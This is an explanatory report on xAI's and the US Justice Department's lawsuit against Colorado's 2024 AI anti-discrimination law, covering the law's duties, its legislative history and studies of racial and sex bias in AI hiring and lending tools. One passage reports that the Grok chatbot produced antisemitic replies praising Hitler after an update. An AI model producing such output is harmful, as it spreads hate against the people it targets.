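# The xAI and Justice Department lawsuit against Colorado's AI anti-discrimination law

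## What happened between Colorado, xAI and the Justice Department?

*X.AI LLC v. Weiser* is a lawsuit in the federal trial court in Denver about a Colorado law on artificial intelligence. The law, Senate Bill 24-205 ("the 2024 law"), made Colorado the first state with general rules for AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or a place at school. It covered businesses that build or substantially modify such systems (developers) and businesses that use them to make or inform decisions about people (deployers). Both would have had to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination". The term meant unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system and disfavors people because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability.

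xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued in April 2026 to stop the state from enforcing the law, and the US Justice Department joined on xAI's side fifteen days later. The law never took effect. In May 2026 Colorado replaced it with a narrower one, Senate Bill 26-189 ("the 2026 law"), whose main duties begin on January 1, 2027. The case is still open. No judge has ruled on whether either law is constitutional, and Colorado has not yet filed an answer to the claims against it.

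### A law its own signatories wanted to change

Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the state Senate, introduced the bill on April 10, 2024. It passed four weeks later, on the last day of the session. The vote was 41 to 22 in the House and 28 to 7 in the Senate, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that the Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, wrote to the governor that lawmakers had "rushed" and had given companies little chance to test the rules. The association predicted that people would appeal any decision they disliked, since they had no way of knowing whether bias had caused it. Consumer advocates worried that the bill did too little. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties nonprofit, thought the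 enforcement provisions were very weak and the exemption for small businesses was far too broad. He still judged the bill about as good as he could have hoped for, given that its text was based on model legislation from a maker of human-resources software.

Governor Jared Polis, also a Democrat, signed the bill on May 17, 2024, despite speculation at the Capitol that he might veto it. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) quotes his letter to lawmakers, in which he said he signed "with reservations". The law's duties would not start until February 1, 2026, and he was counting on changes before then. He worried that separate rules in every state would slow innovation and weaken competition. In a passage quoted in Route Fifty's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* (2024), he also wrote that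 laws against discrimination generally target intentional conduct, whereas this one meant "regulating the results of AI system use, regardless of intent". He asked the legislature to reconsider that approach.

Polis was drawing on the distinction American lawyers make between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, as when a bank charges a Black borrower a higher interest rate because he is Black. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice harms one protected group more than others, whatever the intent. In the classic example, *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a power company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on aptitude tests for its better jobs. The requirements applied to everyone, but they shut out Black workers at a much higher rate, and the company could not show that they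 had much to do with performing the jobs well. The Supreme Court held that this violated federal employment law. Similarly, AI software that marks down résumés with gaps in employment will tend to hurt women who stopped work to raise children, even if it has no information about applicants' sex.

Polis somewhat overstated how unusual the bill was, since federal employment law had covered unintended discriminatory effects for half a century. But he had identified one of the features that the Justice Department would attack two years later.

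Less than four weeks after the signing, the governor, Rodriguez and Philip Weiser publicly promised to revise the law. Weiser, a Democrat, is Colorado's elected attorney general, the state's chief law-enforcement officer, and the only official who could enforce the law. In an open letter of June 13, 2024, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez (2024) promised to narrow the definition of AI to the riskiest systems and to focus the rules on developers rather than smaller companies that merely use AI inside ordinary software. They also wanted to drop the duty to disclose risks in advance and have the attorney general investigate after the fact, as in other areas of law, and they were open to delaying the law.

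Nearly a year passed before the legislature took up a repair bill. On May 5, 2025, Weiser (2025), in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, told the Senate committee that the proposal was inadequate and asked lawmakers to delay the law by a year if they could not fix it in the remaining days. Because deployers include almost any organization that adopts modern software, he said, policing their duties would be "a massive enforcement challenge" for his department. The same day, Weiser, Polis, Denver's mayor and three of the state's members of Congress asked the legislature to put off the law until January 2027, according to xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). Rodriguez abandoned his bill for lack of support. The session then ended without changes or a delay, according to KUNC (2025), a Colorado public radio station.

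Polis tried again in August 2025, when he put the AI law on the agenda of a special session he had called mainly to fill a $750 million hole in the state budget. One Sunday night, the legislature seemed close to a deal with consumer advocates and the technology industry. The deal had collapsed by Monday morning, according to The Colorado Sun (2025), and Rodriguez told his colleagues that he was giving up until 2026. The sides could not agree on liability. Under one proposal, either a developer or a deployer could have been held responsible for all of a harm that both had helped to cause.

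The legislature managed only to move the starting date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Even this divided the Democrats. Representative Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the original law, took her name off the delay bill and accused big technology companies of refusing to accept any liability. Polis signed the delay on August 28, as Plural's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025) records.

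In October, Governor Polis gave the problem to a working group he had chosen, in which business and technology representatives often disagreed with unions and civil-rights advocates. The group met privately for five months. The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* reports that Polis announced unanimous agreement on a draft on March 17, 2026. The draft removed the audit requirements and relied on notices to the people affected, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Law to Target Transparency Under Gov. Polis Rewrite* (2026). But nobody had introduced it as a bill when xAI sued on April 9. The legislative session had about a month left, the law was due to take effect in less than three months, and two earlier attempts to fix it had failed.

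xAI has made good use of this history. In its complaint xAI quotes the governor's reservations and a remark of Weiser's from August 2025 that the law was "really problematic", and it concludes that both men had acknowledged fundamental flaws. They had certainly acknowledged flaws. Yet the open letter of 2024 and Weiser's testimony of 2025 concern cost, timing and workability, and neither document raises a constitutional doubt. Both also favor shifting duties away from deployers and toward developers, a change that would have done little to help a developer like xAI.

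### The lawsuit

xAI is Elon Musk's AI company. It is a Nevada company with its headquarters in Palo Alto, California, and it has no offices in Colorado, though it has customers there. Its main product, Grok, is a large language model, a program that learns patterns from a vast body of text and generates answers to whatever a user types. Most people know Grok as a chatbot. As xAI points out, however, recruiters can also use it to screen résumés, and mortgage brokers can use it to process documents and speed up their decisions on loans. The company argues that such uses make Grok a "high-risk" system under the 2024 law, and this is the basis on which it claims a right to sue.

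In the complaint, xAI describes Grok as guided only by evidence and reason, and accuses Colorado of trying to make it promote the state's views, especially on racial justice. KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026) reports these claims alongside a July 2025 episode in which Grok, shortly after an update, produced a barrage of antisemitic replies praising Adolf Hitler and then went offline for a time.

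The main events since then fit in a few lines:

- April 9, 2026: xAI sued Weiser in the federal district court in Denver.
- April 24, 2026: the Justice Department asked to join the case, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico agreed the same day.
- April 27, 2026: Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved an agreement under which Colorado may not start enforcement for the time being and the case is on hold.
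- May 14, 2026: Polis signed the 2026 law, the date given in LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026).
- October 2, 2026: a lawyer withdrew from the case, which is the latest step on a docket last updated on November 16.

The court dates come from the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. According to the docket, the Justice Department attached its complaint to its April 24 motion, and the clerk entered the complaint as a separate filing that day, so any account that dates it to May is mistaken.

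The department had never before intervened in a case against a state's regulation of AI, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). In its announcement, the department objected that the law would make companies prevent unintentional disparate impact while exempting some discrimination meant to advance "diversity". The second objection refers to the 2024 law's diversity exception, which exempted AI used solely to widen a pool of applicants, customers or participants to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. Weiser's office declined to comment, The Colorado Sun reported. The office has not had to reply in court either, because the order of April 27 suspended its June 12 deadline to answer, along with the other deadlines.

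xAI sued Weiser "in his official capacity", meaning as the holder of his office rather than personally, and did not sue Colorado itself. The Constitution generally shields states from private lawsuits in federal court. Under *Ex parte Young*, a 1908 Supreme Court decision, a company can instead sue the official who would enforce the law it objects to, provided that it asks for an order about future conduct. xAI wants the court to forbid enforcement. Weiser cannot run again because of term limits, and Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold* reports that Griswold, Colorado's secretary of state, won the November 2026 election to succeed him. When she takes office in January, she will automatically replace him as defendant under federal procedure, and the case will continue.

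xAI makes six constitutional claims. They rest on freedom of speech, on the limits to a state's power over interstate commerce, on due process (which forbids laws too vague to follow) and on the equal protection of the laws. A good deal turns on how demanding a test the judge applies to them. Most economic regulation survives if the state had any rational reason for it. On its speech claims xAI asks for strict scrutiny, the hardest test in constitutional law, under which a law must serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* gives the second half in the stricter form usual in speech cases: the state must use the least restrictive means available.

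Courts also apply strict scrutiny to racial classifications. In 1989 the Supreme Court used it to strike down a Richmond, Virginia, rule that required the city's building contractors to pass at least 30 percent of each contract's value to minority-owned firms. Remedying discrimination can be a compelling interest, but Richmond had not produced adequate evidence of discrimination in its own construction trade or tied the 30 percent figure to any particular injury.

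A constitutional case can take years, so a company challenging a law can ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks enforcement while the case goes on. The company must show, among other things, that it is likely to win and that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that no later judgment could repair. xAI has already failed to get an injunction in Minnesota, where it sued the attorney general in July 2026 over a ban on AI tools that generate realistic nude images from ordinary pictures of people. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that the judge refused the injunction in September, mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law passed before suing and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed.

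xAI sued in Colorado 82 days before the law was due to take effect. It has not yet had to ask for an injunction because the state agreed to delay enforcement. Under an April 27 order, xAI's injunction request is due within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules to implement the law or its replacement. Those rules were still an interim draft when the attorney general's office held a public hearing on them on October 26, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce.

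## What would the 2024 law have required of AI companies?

The 2024 law regulated AI according to how people use it. A chatbot that helped a student with homework fell almost entirely outside the law, but the same chatbot came under its main duties if a landlord relied on it to rank tenants. The signed text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), is narrower in several places than the description given by xAI, which opposes the law.

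### Which systems the law covered

The law defined an AI system as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions. Nearly all the duties applied only to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that, when used, made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in making one. A decision was consequential if it had a significant effect on whether a Colorado resident could get any of the following, or on its cost or terms: education, employment, financial and lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services.

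The term "substantial factor" is hard to interpret because the two parts of its definition do not fit together well. Under the first part, a factor was substantial if an AI system generated it, it assisted in the decision, and it was capable of altering the outcome. The second part added that the term "includes any use" of AI to generate content, a prediction or a recommendation about a consumer that someone uses as a basis for the decision. xAI argues that this leaves the word "substantial" with no meaning. In its example, a judge has AI compile a spreadsheet of clerkship applicants with their law schools and grades. The law applies because the judge relies on the spreadsheet in hiring, even though the AI has introduced no bias.

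xAI has a point about the drafting, though a spreadsheet with a wrongly copied grade could cost somebody a job. Its other example, interview questions written by Grok, is weaker. At that point in the complaint xAI quotes the definition with an ellipsis in place of some words, and the missing words include the requirement that the content be "concerning a consumer". A standard list of questions for every candidate does not concern any consumer in particular. (xAI does quote the full definition elsewhere.)

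The law excluded from its high-risk category systems intended for a narrow procedural task, and systems that look for patterns in past decisions and are not meant to override a human's judgment without proper review. It also listed 18 kinds of ordinary technology, among them calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers and spam filters. The list included technology that answers consumers' questions in natural language, which fits chatbots, provided that a use policy prohibits discriminatory or harmful content. The list had very little effect, because any technology on it lost the exclusion if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one, and a system that did neither was already outside the high-risk category.

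### What counted as discrimination

The law defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful" differential treatment or impact. The word "unlawful" is important because it excluded differences in treatment or impact that were lawful.

A mortgage lender that requires a steady income will turn down some groups more often than others. The federal Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court read it in 2015, forbids some unintended disparities of this kind, but a lender can defend a policy that serves a valid interest. If "unlawful" in the 2024 law refers to laws like this one, a gap in approval rates counted as algorithmic discrimination only if another law already prohibited it.

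xAI reads the definition much more broadly. It argues that the law targeted "raw statistical imbalances" with no discriminatory motive behind them, a reading that gives "unlawful" nothing to do. In another part of the complaint, where xAI wants to show that Colorado would gain little from the law, it points out that federal and state statutes "already prohibit discriminatory outcomes" in the same fields. If that is right, much of what Colorado called algorithmic discrimination was illegal before 2024.

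xAI's broader reading has some support. The legislature did not identify the laws that make a disparity unlawful. It also protected some characteristics, such as limited proficiency in English, that the main federal statutes do not name, and a court could take this as a sign that Colorado meant to set its own standard. Still, the narrower reading seems better. Courts try to give every word of a statute some effect, and the broad reading is circular: a disparity would be unlawful because this law covers it, but this law covers only unlawful disparities.

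The legislature also narrowed the definition while considering the bill. The definition in the Colorado Senate Judiciary Committee's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* applied if an AI system "materially increases the risk of" unlawful treatment or impact. The final text applied only if the use of the system results in such treatment or impact.

The definition left out a company's tests of its own systems for bias, the conduct of private clubs, and anything covered by the diversity exception, which xAI and the Justice Department argue is unconstitutional.

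### What developers would have owed

The duty of reasonable care covered known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. For developers, it covered only risks "arising from the intended and contracted uses" of the system, not from every use a customer might find. xAI quotes this limit when describing the duty but omits it when arguing that the duty is vague and would censor what Grok's users receive. The law set no numerical target for outcomes, and no provision required developers to retrain a model. Much of xAI's speech claim depends on whether reasonable care would have forced them to do so in practice.

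The other duties mostly concerned information. A developer had to give its business customers:

- a general statement of the system's foreseeable uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses
- high-level summaries of the kinds of training data
- the system's known limitations, including risks of algorithmic discrimination
- an account of how the developer had tested the system and what it had done to reduce those risks
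- instructions on how to use the system, how not to use it, and how a person should monitor it.

The law also required developers to give customers, as far as feasible, whatever they needed to assess the system themselves. Developers had to summarize on their websites the kinds of high-risk systems they offered and how they managed the risk of discrimination. The attorney general could demand the documents developers gave customers, but would have had to withhold them from public-records requests. Developers did not have to reveal trade secrets to customers or the public.

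A developer also had 90 days to warn the attorney general and all known deployers of discrimination risks if its own testing showed that the system had caused algorithmic discrimination, or probably had, or if it received a credible report of such discrimination from a deployer. xAI complains that it cannot tell how many consumer reports would start the 90-day clock. On the text, consumer complaints alone would not have started it, because the report had to come from a deployer. The law did leave open what makes a report "credible", which is a fairer question.

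Any business that offered an AI system meant to interact with consumers would also have had to make sure consumers knew they were dealing with AI, whether or not the system was put to a high-risk use. The law made an exception where this would be obvious to a reasonable person, which probably applies to the Grok app.

### What deployers would have owed

Deployers owed the same duty of reasonable care as developers, but theirs was not limited to intended and contracted uses. They also had to run a reasonable written risk-management program, judged by published standards such as the AI framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and by the size of the business and the sensitivity of its data. Deployers had to complete an impact assessment of each high-risk system every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. The assessment had to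 cover the system's purpose, its data, its known limitations, any foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination and what the deployer had done about that risk.

The law would also have required deployers to tell people, before making a decision about them, that they were using AI and for what. If the decision went against the person, the deployer would have had to give the main reasons, including how and how much the AI had contributed, what type of data it had used, and where the data came from. The person could have corrected wrong data and appealed, with human review where technically feasible. A deployer that discovered algorithmic discrimination would have had 90 days to notify the attorney general.

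Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the risk program, the impact assessments and the public website statement if they met certain conditions. The main conditions were that they did not train the system on their own data and used it only for purposes the developer had disclosed to them. They still had to use reasonable care, provide notices and offer appeals.

xAI maintains that it is not a deployer, and that only the developer provisions are at issue in its suit. Its opening summary of the law's burdens nevertheless includes risk programs and impact assessments, which the law required only of deployers.

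### Defenses, exemptions and penalties

A company that met all of its specific duties, and any rules the attorney general added, would have been presumed to have used reasonable care. For most companies, this presumption would have been the practical benefit of completing the paperwork. To rebut it, the attorney general would have had to produce evidence that the company had not used reasonable care.

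A company that had broken the law could avoid liability by proving an affirmative defense. It had to show that it had found and fixed the violation through user feedback, an internal review or adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. It also had to show that it complied with a recognized risk framework, which could be NIST's framework together with the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, another framework at least as strict, or one that the attorney general had designated.

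Several industries had exemptions. A bank or credit union counted as compliant if its regulators already examined it under AI rules at least as strict, and so did an insurer covered by Colorado's separate insurance law. Systems that a federal agency had approved were exempt, as were most systems that the federal government bought. The exemption for federal purchases would have covered most uses of Grok under xAI's 2025 agreement to supply federal agencies, though not its use in decisions about jobs or housing. Another clause removed any obligation that would adversely affect a person's freedom of speech or of the press. A company that relied on an exemption had to prove that it qualified.

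Only the attorney general could enforce the 2024 law, so a rejected job applicant could not sue under it. She could still bring any claims she had under existing discrimination law, and the company could not use the 2024 law's presumption or affirmative defense against those claims. The 2024 law made a violation an unfair trade practice, which carries a penalty of up to $20,000 per violation under Colorado's existing consumer-protection statute. That statute counts each affected consumer or transaction separately, so a lender that failed to notify 100 applicants would have risked as much as $2 million in penalties.

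### A mortgage broker in Denver

Suppose a Denver mortgage broker with 12 employees buys a business subscription to Grok. Grok reads each applicant's pay slips, tax returns and bank statements, then writes a summary of income and debts. The broker uses the summaries to decide which loans to suggest and which applications to send to lenders.

Grok would very likely have been a high-risk system here because the summary is about a consumer, the broker relies on it, and a mistake about income could change the result. The lender makes the final decision on the loan, but the law did not require the business using the AI to make that decision itself. If Grok only sorted the documents into folders, it would probably not have been a substantial factor. Fraud checks, another use that xAI mentions, would have counted if the broker dropped applicants because of them, even though anti-fraud software is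 on the list of excluded technologies.

xAI would have owed the broker the documents described above, and it would have needed a public statement on its website. It would also have had to take reasonable care that Grok did not produce unlawful disparities in mortgage work, provided that this was an intended and contracted use. It would have owed the applicants nothing directly.

The broker would have had to tell applicants about Grok before making any decision. If it then rejected a self-employed woman because Grok had misread her tax return, it would have had to give her the main reasons and explain Grok's part in the decision. She could have corrected the misread figure and asked for a person to review the decision. With only 12 employees, the broker could probably have skipped the risk program and the yearly assessment. But it would have lost this small-business relief if xAI's document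 on Grok's uses did not cover mortgage files.

Suppose the broker notices that Grok regularly understates income from several part-time jobs, and that Latino applicants have lost loans because of this far more often than others. A plain error serves no business purpose, so the disparity would be hard to defend under fair-lending law. The broker would have had to notify the attorney general within 90 days, but would not have had to tell xAI. If the broker did tell xAI, and the report was credible, xAI would have had 90 days to warn the attorney general and every other deployer it knew of.

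### Was Grok covered at all?

To keep its right to sue, xAI has to argue that the law applies to it, which companies usually deny when a law is burdensome. The standard is fairly low. xAI relies on a 2014 Supreme Court decision that requires a plaintiff to show only that a law "arguably" forbids what it wants to do and that there is a credible threat of enforcement.

xAI's own contracts complicate the question. When xAI sued, its consumer terms barred using the chatbot for "high-stakes automated decisions" about credit, jobs, housing, insurance and similar matters. Its business terms had no such express ban. A month later, xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for businesses still had none. It required customers to obey the law, follow the company's use policy and check the accuracy of Grok's output, including by human review.

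A ban in the consumer terms would not by itself have taken Grok outside the law, which defined a high-risk system by what it does in use, whether or not the developer permits that use. But the ban would have limited xAI's duty of care. If a broker ignored the terms and let the consumer app decide on applicants, the duty would not have covered that decision, because it was hardly an intended or contracted use.

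But the ban covered only automated decisions, while the law also covered decisions in which a person considered AI output. A broker who reads Grok's summary and then makes the decision himself has arguably not made an automated decision, so he may comply with the terms while still using Grok as a substantial factor.

The case for coverage is much stronger for xAI's business products. Besides its mortgage and résumé examples, xAI says that businesses already use these products to assist decisions in health care and legal services, and that it is gaining customers in lending, insurance and housing. Having pleaded this, xAI could hardly deny that such uses are intended. It is less clear that they are also "contracted," because a general business license does not specify uses such as mortgage lending. xAI has business customers in Colorado, but the complaint's description of its enterprise work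 does not identify one that uses Grok for a consequential decision about a Colorado resident.

Even so, xAI probably meets the low threshold for its business products. The law's definitions leave unclear how much of Grok it would have covered as a result. The chatbot and the business products run on the same underlying model, and xAI treats that model as a single high-risk system. Colorado could reply that the system is the particular product a customer deploys, which would leave most chatbot conversations outside the law's main duties.

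xAI's position on consumer use has since become harder to read. By October 2026 the company behind Grok was using the name SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for consumers no longer spell out the ban on high-stakes automated decisions. They refer users to SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, which applies to businesses as well and tells everyone to comply with the law and not to harm people. The new wording came too late to affect anyone's duties under the 2024 law, which Colorado had replaced in May.

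## Do AI decision tools discriminate, and what does reducing it involve?

Both complaints against Colorado depend on factual claims as well as legal ones. xAI says that the 2024 law cites no evidence that AI systems cause discrimination, and it calls the state's concerns speculative. It also says that obeying the law would have meant redesigning, retraining or constraining Grok. The Justice Department argues, in a passage quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, that the law "coerces deployers to engage in demographic-conscious use of AI".

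The text of the law does lack findings, but "speculative" is too strong. xAI's own complaint cites several studies that found bias, to argue that private researchers already publish such information and so Colorado does not need to demand it from developers.

### The same résumé with a different name

Most tests for bias use matched applications, which are identical except for a name or some other sign of race or sex. If the answers differ on average, the sign must have caused the difference. Economists have long tested human employers this way. In a 2022 experiment at 108 Fortune 500 companies, applicants with white-sounding names heard back 1.6 percentage points more often than applicants with Black-sounding names who applied to the same employer.

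In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) repeated that experiment with 14 language models in place of the employers. They took about 6,000 real entry-level job postings and made four pairs of applicants for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. Each model had to act as a hiring manager and decide whether to offer each applicant a phone interview. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, favored white names by 2.12 points. None of the 13 later models significantly favored white names, and nine favored Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favored men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models with results for sex favored women, by as much as 5.80 points.

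Grok 4.1 Fast, one of the 14 models, favored Black names by 0.40 points, or about four extra interviews per 1,000 applicants. A gap that small could easily arise by chance when researchers test so many models, and it was not statistically significant after the usual correction for this.

The direction of bias also depends on what the model is asked to do. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. If an employer hired everyone who scored at least 80, white women would be 1.4 percentage points more likely to get the job than similar white men, and Black women 1.7 points more likely. Black men would be 1.4 points less likely. So GPT-3.5 favored women when it gave scores, but men when it gave yes-or-no answers to Gao and colleagues. The two teams may have used different versions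 of the model, and their résumés differed, but a company that tested only one of these tasks could draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

Comparing applicants side by side changes the results again. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose between a man and a woman for things like promotions, mortgages and university places. Rozado ran each choice twice, swapping the candidates' sexes. In 23,983 decisions, the models picked the woman 56.4 percent of the time. They picked whichever candidate came first in the prompt 57.2 percent of the time, so order mattered slightly more than sex. For unwelcome outcomes, such as a layoff or an eviction, the models picked men 51.3 percent of the time. Differences by ethnicity were tiny.

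Salary estimates can favor men instead. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions more on average, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent, or roughly $600 to $1,700 a year on a $60,000 salary. Much of the gap came from wording the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. They reran 300 résumés with only the name, title and pronouns differing between the male and female versions. Three of four models still gave the male version a higher estimate when told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but only one of the four did when told to act as a senior expert.

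These experiments show small biases that vary with the model and the task, and in many newer models the bias is against white or male candidates. They do not show that AI hiring tools generally disfavor women and minorities. These results help xAI less than they may seem to, because the 2024 law protected people of every race and sex. A tool that unlawfully turned down white men because of their race or sex would also have discriminated under the law's definition, unless the diversity exception applied. Researchers have known about bias in this direction since at least 2023, when, as xAI notes, engineers at Anthropic reported that the company's Claude 2 model favored women and nonwhite people in some hypothetical decisions.

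### Loans

The results for lending are less mixed. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2024, revised August 2025), Bowen, Stein and colleagues varied the applicant's race and credit score in data from real mortgage applications, then asked language models whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. Black applicants needed credit scores about 52 points higher than otherwise identical white applicants for the same chance of approval, and about 22 points higher for the same interest rate. With GPT-4 Turbo, the main model tested, the gap in approval rates was 8.5 percentage points for applicants with average credit scores and 13.3 points for those with low scores. Eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI showed similar patterns.

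In the main experiment, the application stated the borrower's race, which a real lender's system should not do. But the gaps also appeared when the only clue to race was the borrower's name, or a city with a larger Black population. Bowen and colleagues do not expect banks to let an off-the-shelf chatbot decide on mortgages. The more likely danger is a broker relying on a chatbot's summaries with the applicants' names on them, as in the last section's example.

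### Gaps without any sign of race

Matched applications reveal disparate treatment but are poor at revealing disparate impact. Suppose a tool marks down everyone who went to a community college. Both members of a matched pair lose the same number of points, so the test shows no difference, even if far more Black than white applicants went to community colleges. Researchers have to compare each group's success rate to find this kind of gap.

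The usual test for disparate impact in American employment law is the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. It compares a group's selection rate with that of the group selected at the highest rate. If the first rate is less than 80% of the second, that suggests a disparate impact. This is only a rule of thumb, and a low ratio does not prove a violation, because the employer may have a good reason for the practice. Colorado's 2024 law did not mention the rule.

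Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, applied this yardstick to about 10,000 real pairings of candidates and jobs. They removed names and other personal details from the résumés and did not give the models anyone's race or sex. Each model scored the candidates, and those at or above its median score passed. GPT-4o passed 76.6 percent of Asian candidates, 68.5 percent of white candidates, 65.9 percent of Black candidates and 59.3 percent of Native American candidates. Dividing the lowest rate by the highest gives a ratio of 0.77. Across nine language models, the worst ratio by race ranged from 0.64 to 0.81, and only one model's was above 0.8.

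The tenth tool in the study had a ratio of 0.96 and was also the most accurate. Given one candidate who had succeeded and one who had not, it ranked the successful one higher 85 percent of the time, while the best language model did so 77 percent of the time. The tool belongs to Eightfold, the hiring-software company where Anzenberg and colleagues work, so they had a strong reason to want this result. "Success" in their data meant an interview, an offer or a job, and those depend on human decisions that may themselves be biased. Some of the groups were small, and the margin of error for GPT-4o's ratio extends above 0.8. Even with these doubts, the study is decent evidence that accuracy does not always require a large gap between groups.

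The study by Anzenberg and colleagues is weaker evidence of discrimination in the legal sense because the researchers did not compare equally qualified candidates. Part of each gap may therefore reflect differences in experience or skills that an employer may lawfully consider.

These were all tests, and none followed real applicants in Colorado. Claims about real decisions are now reaching the courts. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a maker of hiring software, must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. These are allegations so far. Colorado could fairly say that the risk of discrimination was known when it legislated, but it would have a harder time showing how often its residents had actually been denied a job or a loan because of AI.

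### Where group membership comes in

A company that finds a gap can reduce it in several ways, which differ in what the company has to change and in whether a person's race or sex affects the decision about them.

| Method | What changes | Where race or sex comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding names and similar clues | The information the tool receives | Only in testing |
| Adding an instruction against bias | The prompt | Only in testing |
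| Changing the training data or fine-tuning | The model | In the training examples and in testing |
| Dropping a feature that does not predict performance | The scoring formula | Only in testing |
| Choosing among equally accurate models | Which model the company uses | In testing, to compare the models |
| Setting separate cut-offs | The score that each group needs | In every decision |

Hiding information is the simplest method, and it works best against disparate treatment. When Rozado deleted the line stating each candidate's ethnicity, the small ethnic differences disappeared, even though the names remained. Deleting the gender line helped less. The models still chose the woman 54.1 percent of the time, probably because first names revealed the candidates' sex. Hiding information does not reliably prevent disparate impact, as the gaps in Eightfold's anonymized résumés show.

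Telling a model not to discriminate has had mixed results. When Bowen and colleagues told the model to "use no bias", the gap in mortgage approvals disappeared, and the gap in interest rates fell from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. Keita and colleagues describe a 2025 hiring experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which similar simple instructions stopped working once the researchers added realistic details, and the models favored Black and female candidates by up to 12 points. Instructions are also of little use when the model does not know anyone's race. Anzenberg and colleagues told their models in capital letters not to judge candidates by race or sex, and the ratios were still low.

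Changing the model itself takes more work. A developer can balance the training data by adding "she worked as an engineer" wherever the data contain "he worked as an engineer", an example xAI takes from the research literature. Or the developer can fine-tune the model with further training that rewards it for giving the same answer to matched applications. Both methods use training material that includes race or sex, but the finished model can make a decision without being given an applicant's race or sex.

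xAI warns that developers may overcorrect and create new discrimination. The results of Gao and colleagues make this a reasonable worry. They suspect that later rounds of training turned a bias toward white and male applicants into a bias toward Black and female ones, although they did not test that explanation. But overcorrection is not inevitable. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or by sex.

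Companies that build their own scoring tools can also search for a "less discriminatory" model. A lender might train 50 versions with different features and settings, find that ten predict defaults about equally well, and pick the one of those ten with the smallest gap between groups. Federal employment law contains a similar idea. Even if an employer shows that a test is relevant to the job, a rejected applicant can win by pointing to an equally good alternative that has less disparate impact and that the employer refuses to adopt.

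### An example with 260 places

Suppose a company uses a tool to choose which applicants to interview. The tool selects 200 of the 1,000 applicants in group A (20 percent) and 60 of the 500 in group B (12 percent). Group B's selection rate is 60 percent of group A's, well below four-fifths. If the tool's choices were unrelated to group membership, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times.

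The company looks for the cause and finds that the tool gives extra points to people who rowed at university. Rowing is more common in group A, and the company's records show that rowers do the job no better than anyone else. After the company removes this feature, the tool selects 180 people from group A (18 percent) and 80 from group B (16 percent). The ratio rises to 0.89, and a gap of this size could easily be chance.

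The company still has 260 places, so group A has lost 20 of them. But people had gotten those 20 places because of rowing. The new tool has no data on who belongs to which group, and it scores everyone by the same formula. The company used group membership only to notice the problem and to check the fix.

The company could have reached the same totals, 180 and 80, with separate cut-offs. If everyone originally needed 70 points, it could have kept the points for rowing, raised the cut-off to 71 for group A and lowered it to 66 for group B. An applicant from group B with 68 points would then get an interview, while an applicant from group A with 70 points would not, solely because of their group. Congress banned separate cut-offs by race or sex for employment tests in 1991, so an employer that adopted them to comply with Colorado's law would probably have broken federal law.

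Separate cut-offs also leave the original mistake in place, because the tool still ranks rowers above better applicants in the same group who never rowed. The four-fifths ratio is 0.89 either way, so an outsider cannot tell from the ratio alone whether the company fixed its tool or just adjusted the totals.

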